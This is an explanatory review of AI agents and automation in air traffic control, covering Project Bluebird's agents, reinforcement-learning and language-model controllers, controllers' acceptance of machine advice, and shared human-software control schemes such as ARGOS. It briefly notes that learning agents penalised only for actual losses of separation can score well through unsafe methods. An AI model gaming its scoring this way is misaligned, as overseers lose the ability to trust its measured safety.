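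The rule was designed partly for people who get distracted, so part of its margin may be unnecessary for software. An agent that checks the traffic every few seconds can correct a slow climb sooner than a busy controller can. But it can't correct anything if the radio fails, and a pilot who responds slowly delays its instructions as much as a controller's. The exam results can't show how much of the margin is unnecessary.

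### Testing each clearance before sending it

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, addresses the fault that caused Hawk and Falcon to fail. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard tests a plan in the digital twin before issuing any clearance. The twin projects the traffic up to an hour ahead, first as expected and then with different winds and pilots who are slow to respond. It also simulates 15 minutes without radio contact, during which each aircraft continues on its last clearance. Mallard is designed to accept a plan only if the aircraft stay separated in all of these tests.

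If a plan fails, Mallard takes the earliest conflict and works through a list of standard remedies. For two aircraft meeting head-on, it first moves them sideways, then tries a descent, then a climb. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again. If the remedy creates a new conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that as well, applying up to three remedies in a row before it goes back and tries a different one. If nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which the developers count as a failure.

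Mallard is easier to build because it assumes an airspace with fixed lanes, so the agent chooses among lanes, levels and speeds instead of every possible heading. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so two aircraft flying towards each other can each move to their own left and pass 7 miles apart. This approach would not work in a storm that forced aircraft off the lanes, in which case Kent and colleagues propose returning control to people or using a different tool.

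Mallard is only partly built and has no exam grades yet. Controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly familiar, and it resolved conflicts in early tests on a few of the practice exercises. Unlike Hawk, Mallard would check its clearances in the same twin that runs its exam, so an error in the twin's model of how aircraft fly could make those checks wrong without lowering its grade.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

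Hawk and Mallard depend on rules that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to score higher. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's own learning agent. The agent controlled two aircraft at the same level in an artificial sector, and could turn either one by 10 degrees or do nothing. When it chose several identical turns in a row, the software combined them into one instruction, such as a 70-degree right turn.

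The scoring penalised headings that would bring the aircraft too close if nobody intervened, so the agent was trained to prevent future losses of separation as well as avoid immediate ones. After about 60 hours of training, it let the pair lose separation once in 100 half-hour test runs. Another version, with 37 possible actions instead of five, let this happen nine times after the same training. The smaller set of actions made learning easier, but one loss in 50 hours with only two aircraft is still a poor safety record.

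The agent also issued far too many instructions. When it only had to steer the pair along their routes, combining turns halved the average from 14.5 instructions per run to 7.2. When it also had to keep them apart, the average rose to 81, or one every 22 seconds, which is more radio time than a controller with a full sector could give two flights. The developers had aimed for fewer than 30 per aircraft.

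The two-aircraft test also had no climbs or descents, which the researchers studied separately with a single aircraft. Such simplifications are common. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues point out that an influential agent by Brittain and Wei (2019) could only change aircraft speeds, with all traffic at one level. Sui and colleagues (2023) allowed turns and level changes but considered only one pair of aircraft at a time. Vouros and colleagues (2022) came closer to the full task. They included several aircraft and all three kinds of manoeuvre, but penalised only actual losses of separation. An agent trained that way can score highly by the methods that failed Hawk and Falcon.

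### Language models in the controller's seat

Unlike the Bluebird agents, a language model can talk to pilots. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the radio calls from a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The models received the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time and replied as the controller. The researchers compared these replies with the real controllers' replies, using text-similarity scores and another language model as a judge. They checked the judge's verdicts against a human expert's.

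The models sounded like controllers but often got the content wrong. In one run, a model that had been acknowledging every call answered "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot a new frequency. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controllers' words, it gave the correct instruction. Giving the models a full transcript of another flight improved their answers, but long lists of rules generally made them worse.

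This experiment measures how well the models converse with a pilot, but provides little evidence of how well they keep aircraft separated. The pilot's lines were fixed, so a bad instruction could not send the aircraft the wrong way, and the models did not have to keep it apart from simulated traffic. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Ghazanfari and colleagues mention an earlier language-model agent that resolved conflicts without human help, but a fair comparison with Hawk would need the same exercises and graders.

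### Since August 2025

Hawk's August 2025 grades appear to be the latest published exam results for any of these agents. NATS's March 2026 update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, reports prizes for the project but no new grades. In November 2026, Procter and colleagues wrote that controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon at work often judged them below the standard of good controlling. That study was about whether controllers could understand and trust the agents, and it did not grade the agents on the exam's scale.

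The project also planned a live "shadow" trial for 2026, Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live data from the London Area Control Centre and control digital-twin copies of the aircraft, while human controllers handled the real flights. Data would flow only one way, so the agent could not affect real traffic. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed this trial as an aim, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

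No published test seems to have put a controller and one of these agents in the same sector and compared the team with each of them alone. Karp and Iannotta also describe the closest to this, an earlier trial with recorded traffic. An agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London, while people controlled the sector above it and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the agent and the controllers handled separate traffic in adjacent sectors. How controllers and agents would work together is still undecided. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) outlines two options, in which the controller either supervises an agent that runs the sector or receives recommendations from the agent.

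The tools already exist for a proper comparison of controllers alone, an agent alone and the two together. Pepper and colleagues say that controllers can work in the same simulation as an agent and take over individual aircraft. All three groups could work the same hidden exercises. Instructors could then grade the replays, as they did for the 19 earlier runs, without knowing who had been in control. Project Bluebird has since released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the twin, so other researchers could run such tests too.

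## Why controllers reject sound advice

An AI agent's plans can help only if the controller accepts them. A controller who refuses a correct alert from a conflict probe misses a conflict. Most conflicts have several sound solutions, though, so a controller who turns down a workable manoeuvre may choose another that is just as good and lose only time. The team does worse if the replacement is poorer or comes too late. Participants in NASA's comparison changed fewer than one in ten of the suggestions they used, but participants in other experiments have been much more resistant.

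One possible reason is that software and controllers solve conflicts differently. An algorithm may pick the shortest detour, while a controller may want a manoeuvre that needs no further attention. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, defines its title term as the match between how the machine appears to solve a problem and how the controller solves it. They can match in the solution, such as which aircraft turns and in which direction, or in the reasoning behind it. Experiments have mostly varied the solution, because controllers often find it hard to explain their reasoning.

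### Refusing one's own solution

Earlier projects had tried to write software that resolved conflicts as controllers do, but could not guarantee that it would match any particular controller. In MUFASA, a European project whose main results appeared in 2014, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst avoided this problem by replacing the algorithm with controllers' own solutions, which they recorded and later presented as advice from a machine.

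The 16 volunteers worked at the Shannon centre in Ireland and had an average of 2.5 years' experience. Twelve were en-route controllers, three were trainees who had nearly finished and one worked in a tower. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, which ran at four times normal speed and contained one planned conflict each. All the aircraft flew at one level, so the only remedies were turns and speed changes. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that controllers could meet the same conflict four times without noticing.

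In the fourth week, the same controllers handled the same traffic with an "automated" adviser. Half of its suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solutions, and half gave a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. They knew that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. None reported recognising their own solutions.

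| Source of the advice | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. Controllers refused 64 of the 256 pieces of advice that matched their own solutions, and 111 of the 256 that did not. (The 16 runs that Westin describes for each controller would yield only half that much advice, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the counts.)

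The 18-percentage-point gap may not be due entirely to familiarity. The geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions over others. If most controllers found the better solution, their own solutions were also better on average than the contrasting ones from colleagues. To separate familiarity from quality, the researchers would have had to offer each solution equally often to controllers who had chosen it and controllers who had not.

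Controllers accepted 75% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones, perhaps because they had less time to examine it when traffic was heavy. It made no detectable difference whether the advice needed the controller's approval (level 5 on the National Research Council's scale) or took effect unless the controller vetoed it (level 6). Controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds allowed, so the two arrangements rarely led to different actions.

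### How consistent controllers are

Controllers rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time. Westin tested the simplest explanation, that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way. The analysis covered the manual solutions of 30 people, the 16 from Shannon and 14 from Sweden, nine of whom were trainees. Each had solved the same conflict four times, and counted as consistent if at least three solutions matched.

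Whether two solutions match depends on how one describes them. Turning aircraft A behind B and turning B in front of A are different instructions to different pilots, but both leave B ahead. Westin therefore compared solutions in three ways. The table gives the number of Shannon controllers, out of 16, who were consistent on each:

| Conflict | Moving one aircraft or both | Sending the first aircraft moved in front or behind | Which aircraft ended up ahead |
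|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

Controllers' solutions showed little consistency in their details. The 63 recorded solutions to conflict 2 took 32 different forms, and only one controller regularly chose the same aircraft, kind of manoeuvre and direction.

Westin concluded that controllers are consistent in their broad choices but disagree with one another. However, three matches out of four is a lenient test. Someone choosing between two options by coin toss would pass 62.5% of the time, so about 10 of the 16 controllers would pass by luck. The higher numbers in the last column mostly reflect agreement across the group. In the four conflicts, 92%, 64%, 77% and 94% of all solutions left the same aircraft ahead. If every controller had chosen at random with those odds, roughly 15, 11, 13 and 16 would have passed. The actual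 results are close to this except in conflict 2, where fewer passed. These figures give little evidence that individual controllers have personal styles.

The Swedish data are more suggestive of personal styles. Of the five experienced controllers, four consistently preferred to pass one aircraft behind the other, and one consistently preferred to pass it in front. But five people are too few to establish that controllers have personal styles.

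Inconsistency can explain the 64 refusals even if the controllers didn't dislike machines. A controller who sometimes turns one aircraft and sometimes the other will often be shown their own earlier solution when the alternative looks better to them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) also mention in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that some of the advice was an average of the controller's repeated solutions, not an exact replay of one.

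Personalised advice makes sense only if each controller is consistent and controllers differ from one another. Even then, its value to the team is limited, because software that copied a controller perfectly would make the same mistakes and so, by the formula for combining judgements, add no information. It could still save time. Westin expects the benefit to come from controllers being more willing to use the software, and warns that a good match can raise trust regardless of the advice's quality. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with familiar solutions and gradually introducing better ones as trust grows, but they did not test this.

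Controllers work in pairs and hand positions over to each other, and their training makes their methods consistent so that the next person can understand the plan. Software that encouraged each controller's own habits would also make plans harder for colleagues to understand.

### Advice from a person or a machine

To find out whether controllers object to machines as such, Westin and colleagues told five experienced Swedish controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so there were too few rejections to compare the two sources. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. They rated the supposedly human advice slightly safer and closer to their own methods, and the supposedly automated advice riskier.

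The controllers showed a trace of bias in their opinions but none in their decisions. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a bias that affects decisions. As in NASA's comparison, the acceptance rate was a poor measure of agreement.

### Advice from machine learning

MAHALO, a European project that ended in 2022, replaced the recordings with advice from software. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They report 34 participants and analyse data from 32, of whom 18 were in Italy and 14 in Sweden. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, a later account of the project, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give the total as 36 operational controllers. The Italian group averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish group 17, far more than the participants at Shannon.

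Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a simulated agent that did the routine work and suggested a turn for one conflict in each run. The 18 runs covered every combination of two conflicts, three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

The group-average advice came from a neural network trained on the participants' solutions. The optimised advice ignored their preferences and came from a reinforcement-learning program, which adjusted an existing algorithm to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible. The researchers also planned to train a network for each person, but six solutions per conflict were too few. They instead built the personal advice by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions, so MAHALO did not really test whether software can learn a controller's style.

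The lowest level of explanation showed only a line for the suggested heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added text giving the reason for the turn and the intended miss distance. Controllers could accept the suggestion, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse the turn or change the flight level instead. Those in Sweden could also reject the suggestion and move the other aircraft.

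Controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advice did not favour one kind throughout:

| Conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, crossing at 68 degrees | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, crossing at 134 degrees | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, crossing at 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, crossing at 134 degrees | Personal and group | Optimised |

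Acceptance followed a similar pattern. In the first Italian conflict, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged and made small changes to the other two kinds. In both Swedish conflicts, they generally accepted the personal advice unchanged and often made small changes to the optimised advice. Workload differed between kinds of advice in only one of the four conflicts, the second Italian one. It rose there as the advice became less personal, but no two kinds differed significantly.

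Westin and colleagues report no separate measure of safety, and the closest they come is how far controllers changed the planned miss distance. In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed it by an average of 0.5 miles with optimised advice and about 1.5 miles with the other kinds. In the same conflict in Sweden, the change was 0.7 miles with personal advice and 2.0 miles with optimised advice. These figures measure disagreement better than safety, because a controller who reduces an unnecessarily wide margin does not make the plan dangerous.

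The optimised advice probably did better in Italy than in Sweden because the advice itself differed. In Italy it came early, required a turn of about 15 degrees and aimed for a miss distance of about 7 miles. In Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and aimed for more than 10 miles. The researchers suspected that the miss distance mattered most, so they divided the controllers by how close their usual margin was to the optimised one. Those with similar margins tended to respond better. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation, the typical controller in this group left the miss distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles.

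That analysis made 84 comparisons of small groups, across seven measures, four cases and three levels of explanation. Eleven were significant, where chance alone would produce about four, and one of the 11 went in the opposite direction. Still, it makes sense to personalise the miss distance. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that software look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where that is safe, instead of imitating the controller outright. A setting for the preferred margin would do this without a model of the whole person.

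Tailoring the separation margin to each controller would not have satisfied everyone in MAHALO, because each piece of advice moved only one aircraft, and some controllers prefer to turn both slightly and share the delay. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, also warns that advice can add work, because controllers have to read it and compare it with their own plan.

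### Displays of the safe manoeuvres

The diagram in MUFASA and MAHALO can also help by showing every safe heading and leaving the choice to the controller. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it. The software works out how close the aircraft would come to others on each possible heading, and colours the headings that would break the separation minimum.

For the northbound aircraft in the worked example, the unsafe headings ten minutes before the crossing would run from 2 degrees left of its present course to about 8 degrees right. Two minutes before the crossing, they would run from 10 degrees left to about 35 degrees right. The controller can see at a glance which way needs the smaller turn. A fuller version of the diagram also covers every speed the aircraft can fly.

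Such a display doesn't need to match anyone's style, since people who prefer different solutions can all use it. It also lets a controller check advice against the alternatives. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) note in *Solution space path planning* that Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre put a display of this kind into operation in 2024. They say these tools support controllers effectively but do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, and often fail to lead to the best solution. Most handle only simple choices, such as a detour through one extra waypoint.

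Zou and colleagues' own program searches for longer detours in the same space of safe manoeuvres and records the options it evaluated. It needs about 3 milliseconds per path in a Dutch sector, fast enough for a controller to try out ideas continuously. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers understand its plans better than those of other software.

A display can also influence the controller. Several participants in MUFASA said that under heavy workload they felt "driven" by the diagram, reacted to its colours and cut short their own assessment of the traffic. The diagram also led them to use speed changes, which en-route controllers seldom use. The FAA saw controllers make a similar shift from looking ahead to reacting when it put probe alerts on the radar screen.

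### Better decisions or more compliance

An explanation might persuade controllers to accept advice, or help them tell good advice from bad. Invented numbers show the difference. Out of 100 pieces of advice, 90 are sound and 10 are not:

| | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Persuasive explanation | 81 | 8 | 89 |
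| Informative explanation | 81 | 2 | 83 |

A researcher who recorded only the total would choose the persuasive explanation, even though controllers accept three more unsound plans with it than with no explanation.

MAHALO could not separate the two effects because it included no deliberately unsound advice. More explanation had no overall effect on controllers' responses, but where it made a difference, it often lowered agreement. In the second Italian conflict, it raised agreement with the group-average advice and lowered agreement with the other two kinds. Westin and colleagues suggest that stating the intended miss distance helped controllers see that it differed from their own. CORDIS adds that a good explanation should reduce acceptance of poor advice.

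The nine Swedish trainees in the display experiment said that the fuller diagram made the reasons for a solution easier to understand but was more cluttered. They accepted 72% of the advice with either version. All of that advice was also workable, so the experiment couldn't show whether better understanding helps trainees catch dangerous advice.

Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from MAHALO that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller on duty doesn't know that in advance, and an explanation is most useful when the system is wrong. The closest evidence on this comes from Trapsilawati and colleagues, whose side view of the traffic helped when advice first failed but did not show why the software had chosen its manoeuvre.

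No published experiment with controllers seems to have varied both the explanation and the soundness of the advice. Strickland and colleagues' method would suit such an experiment because it scores people's decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

Explanations have helped controllers find faults in agents. In think-aloud sessions with Project Bluebird's Hawk and Falcon, Procter and colleagues showed controllers which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decisions. Hawk had allowed for a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, but the difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one mile every five minutes. One controller called it "basically nothing". Without the display, the controller would have had to guess the reason for an odd clearance.

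*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes how EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes explanations for developers, for users at work, and for those who review and maintain a system afterwards. Kent and colleagues have built a replay for the Mallard agent that links each conflict to the remedy it chose and the resulting changes of plan, which instructors can step through after an exercise. A controller with two minutes left to act needs something much shorter, perhaps only the miss distance.

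### Trust among controllers

Controllers do not accept everything their human colleagues propose either. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, watched controllers work in two British operations rooms and interviewed them. Controllers who knew a colleague's style well left more unsaid and took shortcuts that moved traffic faster and saved fuel. Controllers worked more formally with unfamiliar or newly qualified colleagues and made their intentions explicit. They had a baseline of trust in a colleague based on training and qualification, which they adjusted through experience.

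The controllers treated their tools in much the same way. They learned which situations a tool handles badly, compared its output with that of other tools and checked it when in doubt. They are trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. The controllers in MAHALO had a similar attitude and were open to the system but reluctant to act on its solutions without inspecting them first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*.

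Controllers have neither kind of trust in a new AI agent, because it has no qualification they recognise and they haven't spent years working with it. Passing an exam like the one Hawk failed could provide the first kind. For the second, the agent would have to behave predictably enough for controllers to learn what to expect from it, and software updates might force them to start again. Cocchioni and colleagues consider machine learning less predictable than conventional algorithms for resolving conflicts, and better suited to planning further ahead.

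### Prejudice or good judgement

Some controllers probably reject advice out of prejudice against automation. Participants in the Swedish experiment gave higher ratings to advice labelled as human, and a controller who distrusts automation from the start may never use it enough to discover that it works. If so, designers should make advice look familiar, at least at first.

But controllers also have good reasons to refuse a plan that would work. Westin cites research by Fothergill and colleagues in which one of the most common strategies was to turn one aircraft behind the other. They call it "set and forget" because it takes a single instruction and needs little monitoring. Turning an aircraft in front is riskier, harder to calculate, and leaves the controller with more to watch, though both manoeuvres may achieve 5 miles of separation in a simulation. NATS instructors failed Falcon on safety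 for a related reason, although it had kept every pair of aircraft apart.

These preferences have exceptions. In MUFASA's fourth conflict, where the traffic favoured passing in front, about 80% of solutions did so. Controllers also sometimes want less separation than the software advises. In MAHALO's second Swedish conflict, the optimised advice aimed for a miss distance of about 10.5 miles, and controllers mostly reduced it. They may have judged the larger detour wasteful or simply preferred their usual margin.

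Researchers could use a simulator to test whether controllers reject advice out of prejudice or good judgement, which the acceptance rate alone doesn't show. They could save the traffic at the moment of each refusal and run it twice, once with the rejected advice and once with the controller's replacement. They could then repeat both runs with a slow climb, a late turn or a failed radio. If the controllers' plans worked better under these disruptions, their refusals would be helping the team. If the rejected plans worked equally well and caused less delay, the controllers would have a reason to accept more of them.

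## Dividing the work between controller and machine

When a controller has to approve every suggestion, the team loses time each time the controller refuses sound advice. Designers can avoid this by deciding in advance who does what. They can split the work by task, so that software detects conflicts, for example, and the controller resolves them. They can split it by flight, so that either the controller or the software fully handles each aircraft. Or they can let the split change with the controller's workload.

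### Splitting the work by task

The National Research Council's panel judged people weak at projecting flight paths, which seems to make conflict detection the obvious task to automate. But controllers also learn the traffic by looking for conflicts, and they may need that knowledge to resolve them. NASA tested this in May 2015 with eight retired en-route controllers, who had an average of 25 years' experience (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*).

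Each controller worked one high-altitude sector alone, with up to 18 aircraft at current traffic levels and 22 in heavier traffic. In one condition, a conflict probe did all the detecting, and the radar screen stayed blank until the probe found a conflict. The screen then showed all the traffic, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller chose a manoeuvre. When the probe predicted no more conflicts, the screen went blank again. In the other condition, controllers watched the traffic throughout and pressed keys to report each conflict they found. They had no trial-planning tool in either condition.

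The researchers measured the time from detection to the clearance that resolved the conflict. Controllers issued this share of their resolutions within 30 seconds:

| Conflicts | Software detected | Controller detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 59% |
| At current traffic | 46% | 56% |
| At 20% more traffic | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| One or both climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

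The difference is in the same direction in every row, but the lower rows are subsets of the data in the first, so they don't independently confirm it. Mercer and colleagues don't report a test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

The controllers also seemed to work differently depending on who detected the conflicts. When the software did, they usually acted soon after the alert appeared and seldom left a conflict until the last 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. When they detected conflicts themselves, they issued many of their clearances in those last 200 seconds. Screen recordings showed that they sometimes waited on purpose, to fit a clearance into a larger plan. A controller who has followed the traffic may know, for example, that a third aircraft will soon move and free a better level. Mercer and colleagues use the term "see and fix" for the way controllers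 worked with automated detection, in which they understand just enough of the situation to solve the problem on the screen.

So controllers responded more slowly when the software detected the conflict, but they generally acted with more time left before the predicted loss of separation. Response times alone can't show which arrangement led to better traffic control.

The method may also explain part of the ten-point gap. Controllers normally keep moving the data blocks on their screens to stop the text overlapping, but they couldn't do this while the screen was blank. They complained of clutter when the traffic reappeared, and may have had to tidy it before acting. The software recorded detections immediately, while a controller might press the keys late and so appear to respond faster. Controllers had probably also studied a pair of aircraft before reporting a conflict, so some of their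 thinking happened before timing began. In both conditions, controllers sometimes waited because an aircraft was still in the neighbouring sector, where they couldn't turn it without permission.

Mercer and colleagues did not intend the blank screen as a way to run a sector. A real probe leaves the traffic in view, so handing over detection probably does less harm in practice. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt what Dekker and Woods (2002) call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. It is also relevant to NASA's three-way comparison, where software detected conflicts and dimmed the other traffic, so the participants may have been seeing and fixing too.

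### Splitting the work by flight

If each aircraft has one owner, the same person or program detects its conflicts, plans its path and issues its clearances. This could produce complementarity without anyone having to judge whose advice is better. Suppose a sector has 1,000 traffic problems, half of them routine and half complex. With invented failure rates, the average number of failures might be:

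| | Routine problems | Complex problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Software alone | 0.5 | 25 | 25.5 |
| Software takes routine, controller takes complex | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The team beats both the controller alone and the software alone, but only if problems are sorted accurately between them. Each complex problem sent to the software by mistake adds 0.04 failures on average, so 50 such mistakes (a tenth of the complex problems) cancel the gain over the controller alone. The example also assumes that the two groups of aircraft never interfere with each other.

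*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports experiments on both difficulties. The participants were working controllers from EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. The automation was simple rule-based software written for the experiments.

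In the first experiment, six controllers each handled the same 90 minutes of traffic and decided which flights to give to the software. They could take a flight back at any time. The software could change an aircraft's level, but it couldn't turn the aircraft or send it on a direct route. It resolved conflicts between its own flights, while the controller resolved "mixed" conflicts between one of the software's flights and one of their own.

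The software had control of the flights for 77% of the total flight time, but the controllers issued 51% of the clearances. They often took over a flight for less than a minute to send it on a direct route. That may be why their workload ratings were not clearly linked to the share of flights they had delegated, though light traffic also left little workload to remove. The share of aircraft under automatic control is therefore a poor measure of how much work the software does.

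Most of the controllers ignored the software's suggestions about which flights to delegate. Three of the six rejected a split by area, in which the software would run one sector and the controller would run the next. They preferred to hand over aircraft that were cruising through and keep those that had to climb or descend among other traffic.

All six said they paid less attention to the software's flights, which appeared in blue, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller was surprised by a conflict alert for a mixed pair after missing the automated aircraft in "a sea of blue". Another experiment in the thesis suggests that unfamiliar flights like this slow controllers down. Ten controllers resolved conflicts on still pictures of traffic, and then one or two automated flights they hadn't seen before appeared. The time they needed to find the new conflicts depended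 mostly on the number of unfamiliar aircraft, not on the total number in the sector.

To find a better rule for sorting flights, de Rooij asked 15 controllers to rate the complexity of individual flights on snapshots of real traffic. The controllers largely agreed on which flights were very simple and which were very complex. Their ratings depended most on whether a flight would interact with others, especially those that would pass within 10 miles at overlapping levels. A single sorting rule might therefore suit most controllers, at least for the easiest flights.

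### When the two groups of aircraft meet

If the controller and the software are each told to avoid the other's aircraft, both may react at once. For example, if two aircraft are in conflict at the same level and each side climbs its own by 1,000 feet, they are still in conflict. One remedy, proposed for human controllers who share an airspace, is a program that works out whose aircraft can move with the least disruption and tells the other controller to keep watch. De Rooij instead tried to prevent these mixed conflicts by sorting the flights differently.

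Fourteen controllers took part in this last experiment, which used a recording of busy traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg. Each worked the same 25 minutes twice, with a different sorting rule each time. Both rules gave the software roughly half the flights.

The "flow" rule gave the software aircraft that had to change level by less than 5,000 feet, plus all arrivals at and departures from Amsterdam. The "interaction" rule used a fast simulation of every flight's expected path. If two aircraft would come within 10 miles of each other at similar levels, the rule assigned both to the controller or both to the software. The software could now send aircraft on direct routes, and it warned controllers up to eight minutes ahead if one of its aircraft would conflict with one of theirs. But controllers had to resolve those conflicts by moving their own aircraft, because this time they couldn't take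 over any of the software's.

De Rooij left out the last five minutes of most comparisons, because the flow rule gave the controllers more flights than the interaction rule then. The main differences were:

| | Flow rule | Interaction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, all controllers together | 8 | 0 |
| Level changes issued by the controller, average | 33 | 41 |
| Controllers who disliked the rule "a great deal" | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

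Under the interaction rule, controllers also spent less of their time checking mixed pairs and more checking pairs that were entirely their own. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the interaction rule, two preferred the flow rule and three had no preference. Workload ratings differed significantly between the two rules only in the last five minutes, when the flow rule had left controllers with more aircraft.

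The eight alerts each involved a different controller and all came under the flow rule, but they arose mainly from one recurring situation. The software brought Amsterdam arrivals down late, into the path of a westbound aircraft assigned to the controller. The other six controllers saw the problem coming and steered around it. Under a standing agreement between sectors, those arrivals should have been at 25,000 feet ten miles before the boundary, but nobody had programmed the software to follow it. Better software might have prevented the alerts under either rule. The result shows how much a shared airspace depends on both sides following the same conventions, but it is weaker evidence about which sorting rule is safer in general.

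The total distance flown was almost the same under the two rules, but individual flights differed when they were assigned to the software under one rule and the controller under the other. Counting each controller's run separately and ignoring differences under half a mile, 109 of these flights took a shorter path under the software and 18 took a shorter path under the controller. The software usually turned aircraft towards their exit point sooner. However, some of the controllers' extra miles came from steering around the late Amsterdam arrivals, and the software had partly caused those detours, so the comparison makes it look more efficient than it was.

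The experiment left out wind and radio calls. It also had no runs in which the controller or the software handled everything, so it can show which way of sharing the work is better but not whether sharing beats either one working alone. Four pairs of controllers handled the same traffic on the day it was recorded, but they also had to talk to pilots and coordinate with other sectors, so their performance isn't a fair baseline. De Rooij cites an earlier experiment by Martin and colleagues (2016), in which full automation performed worse than an intermediate arrangement that involved both controller and software. To show complementarity, the shared arrangement would also have to outperform controllers working alone.

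### ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype

De Rooij's research follows a plan that the Maastricht centre is already pursuing with its ARGOS prototype. Hendrickx's 2023 slides, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, contrast two routes to full automation. In the first, software takes over more and more tasks for all flights, until controllers mostly watch it make decisions. In the second, which Maastricht chose, software takes complete control of simple traffic first, then gradually takes on more traffic. The aim is to skip the stage at which controllers get bored supervising automation that still needs supervision.

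The design has several levels, which de Rooij describes as follows:

| ARGOS level | What the software does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves or rejects plans, and gives the other clearances by voice |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls the rest, and can take flights back |
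| 3 | Controls all flights, and gives an alert when one is beyond its abilities | Monitors on request, or takes over |
| 4 | Controls all flights | Has no role |

Maastricht plans to use the first three levels, and to introduce level 1 gradually so that controllers come to trust the software. Even the second route therefore begins with people approving a machine's suggestions, which brings difficulties over acceptance. EUROCONTROL gives night traffic as an example of when ARGOS might carry out its own solutions.

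According to Hendrickx, the software has to leave a margin that grows with the uncertainty of its predictions. The minimum separation is 5 miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. For the crossing pair in the worked example, the extra 3 miles at eight minutes would absorb an error of about 30 knots in one aircraft's speed. Within those limits, ARGOS searches for a direct route to the exit point, an early climb and a late descent. Its solutions also have to be stable, since a plan that kept changing would be hard to follow.

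ARGOS was still under development in the summer of 2026. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids by 22 June for a programmer to work on the project's screens. On 23 July the agency signed a contract worth up to about €510,000 over at most three years for another programmer, according to EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026). Neither notice gives a date for putting ARGOS into service. No published test seems to have compared ARGOS alone, controllers alone and the two together, and de Rooij's results come from much simpler software.

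### Shifting the share with workload

Traffic comes in bursts, so a fixed split of the work can leave a controller overloaded at one moment and idle the next. The controller changes the split in "adaptable" automation, and the software changes it in "adaptive" automation.

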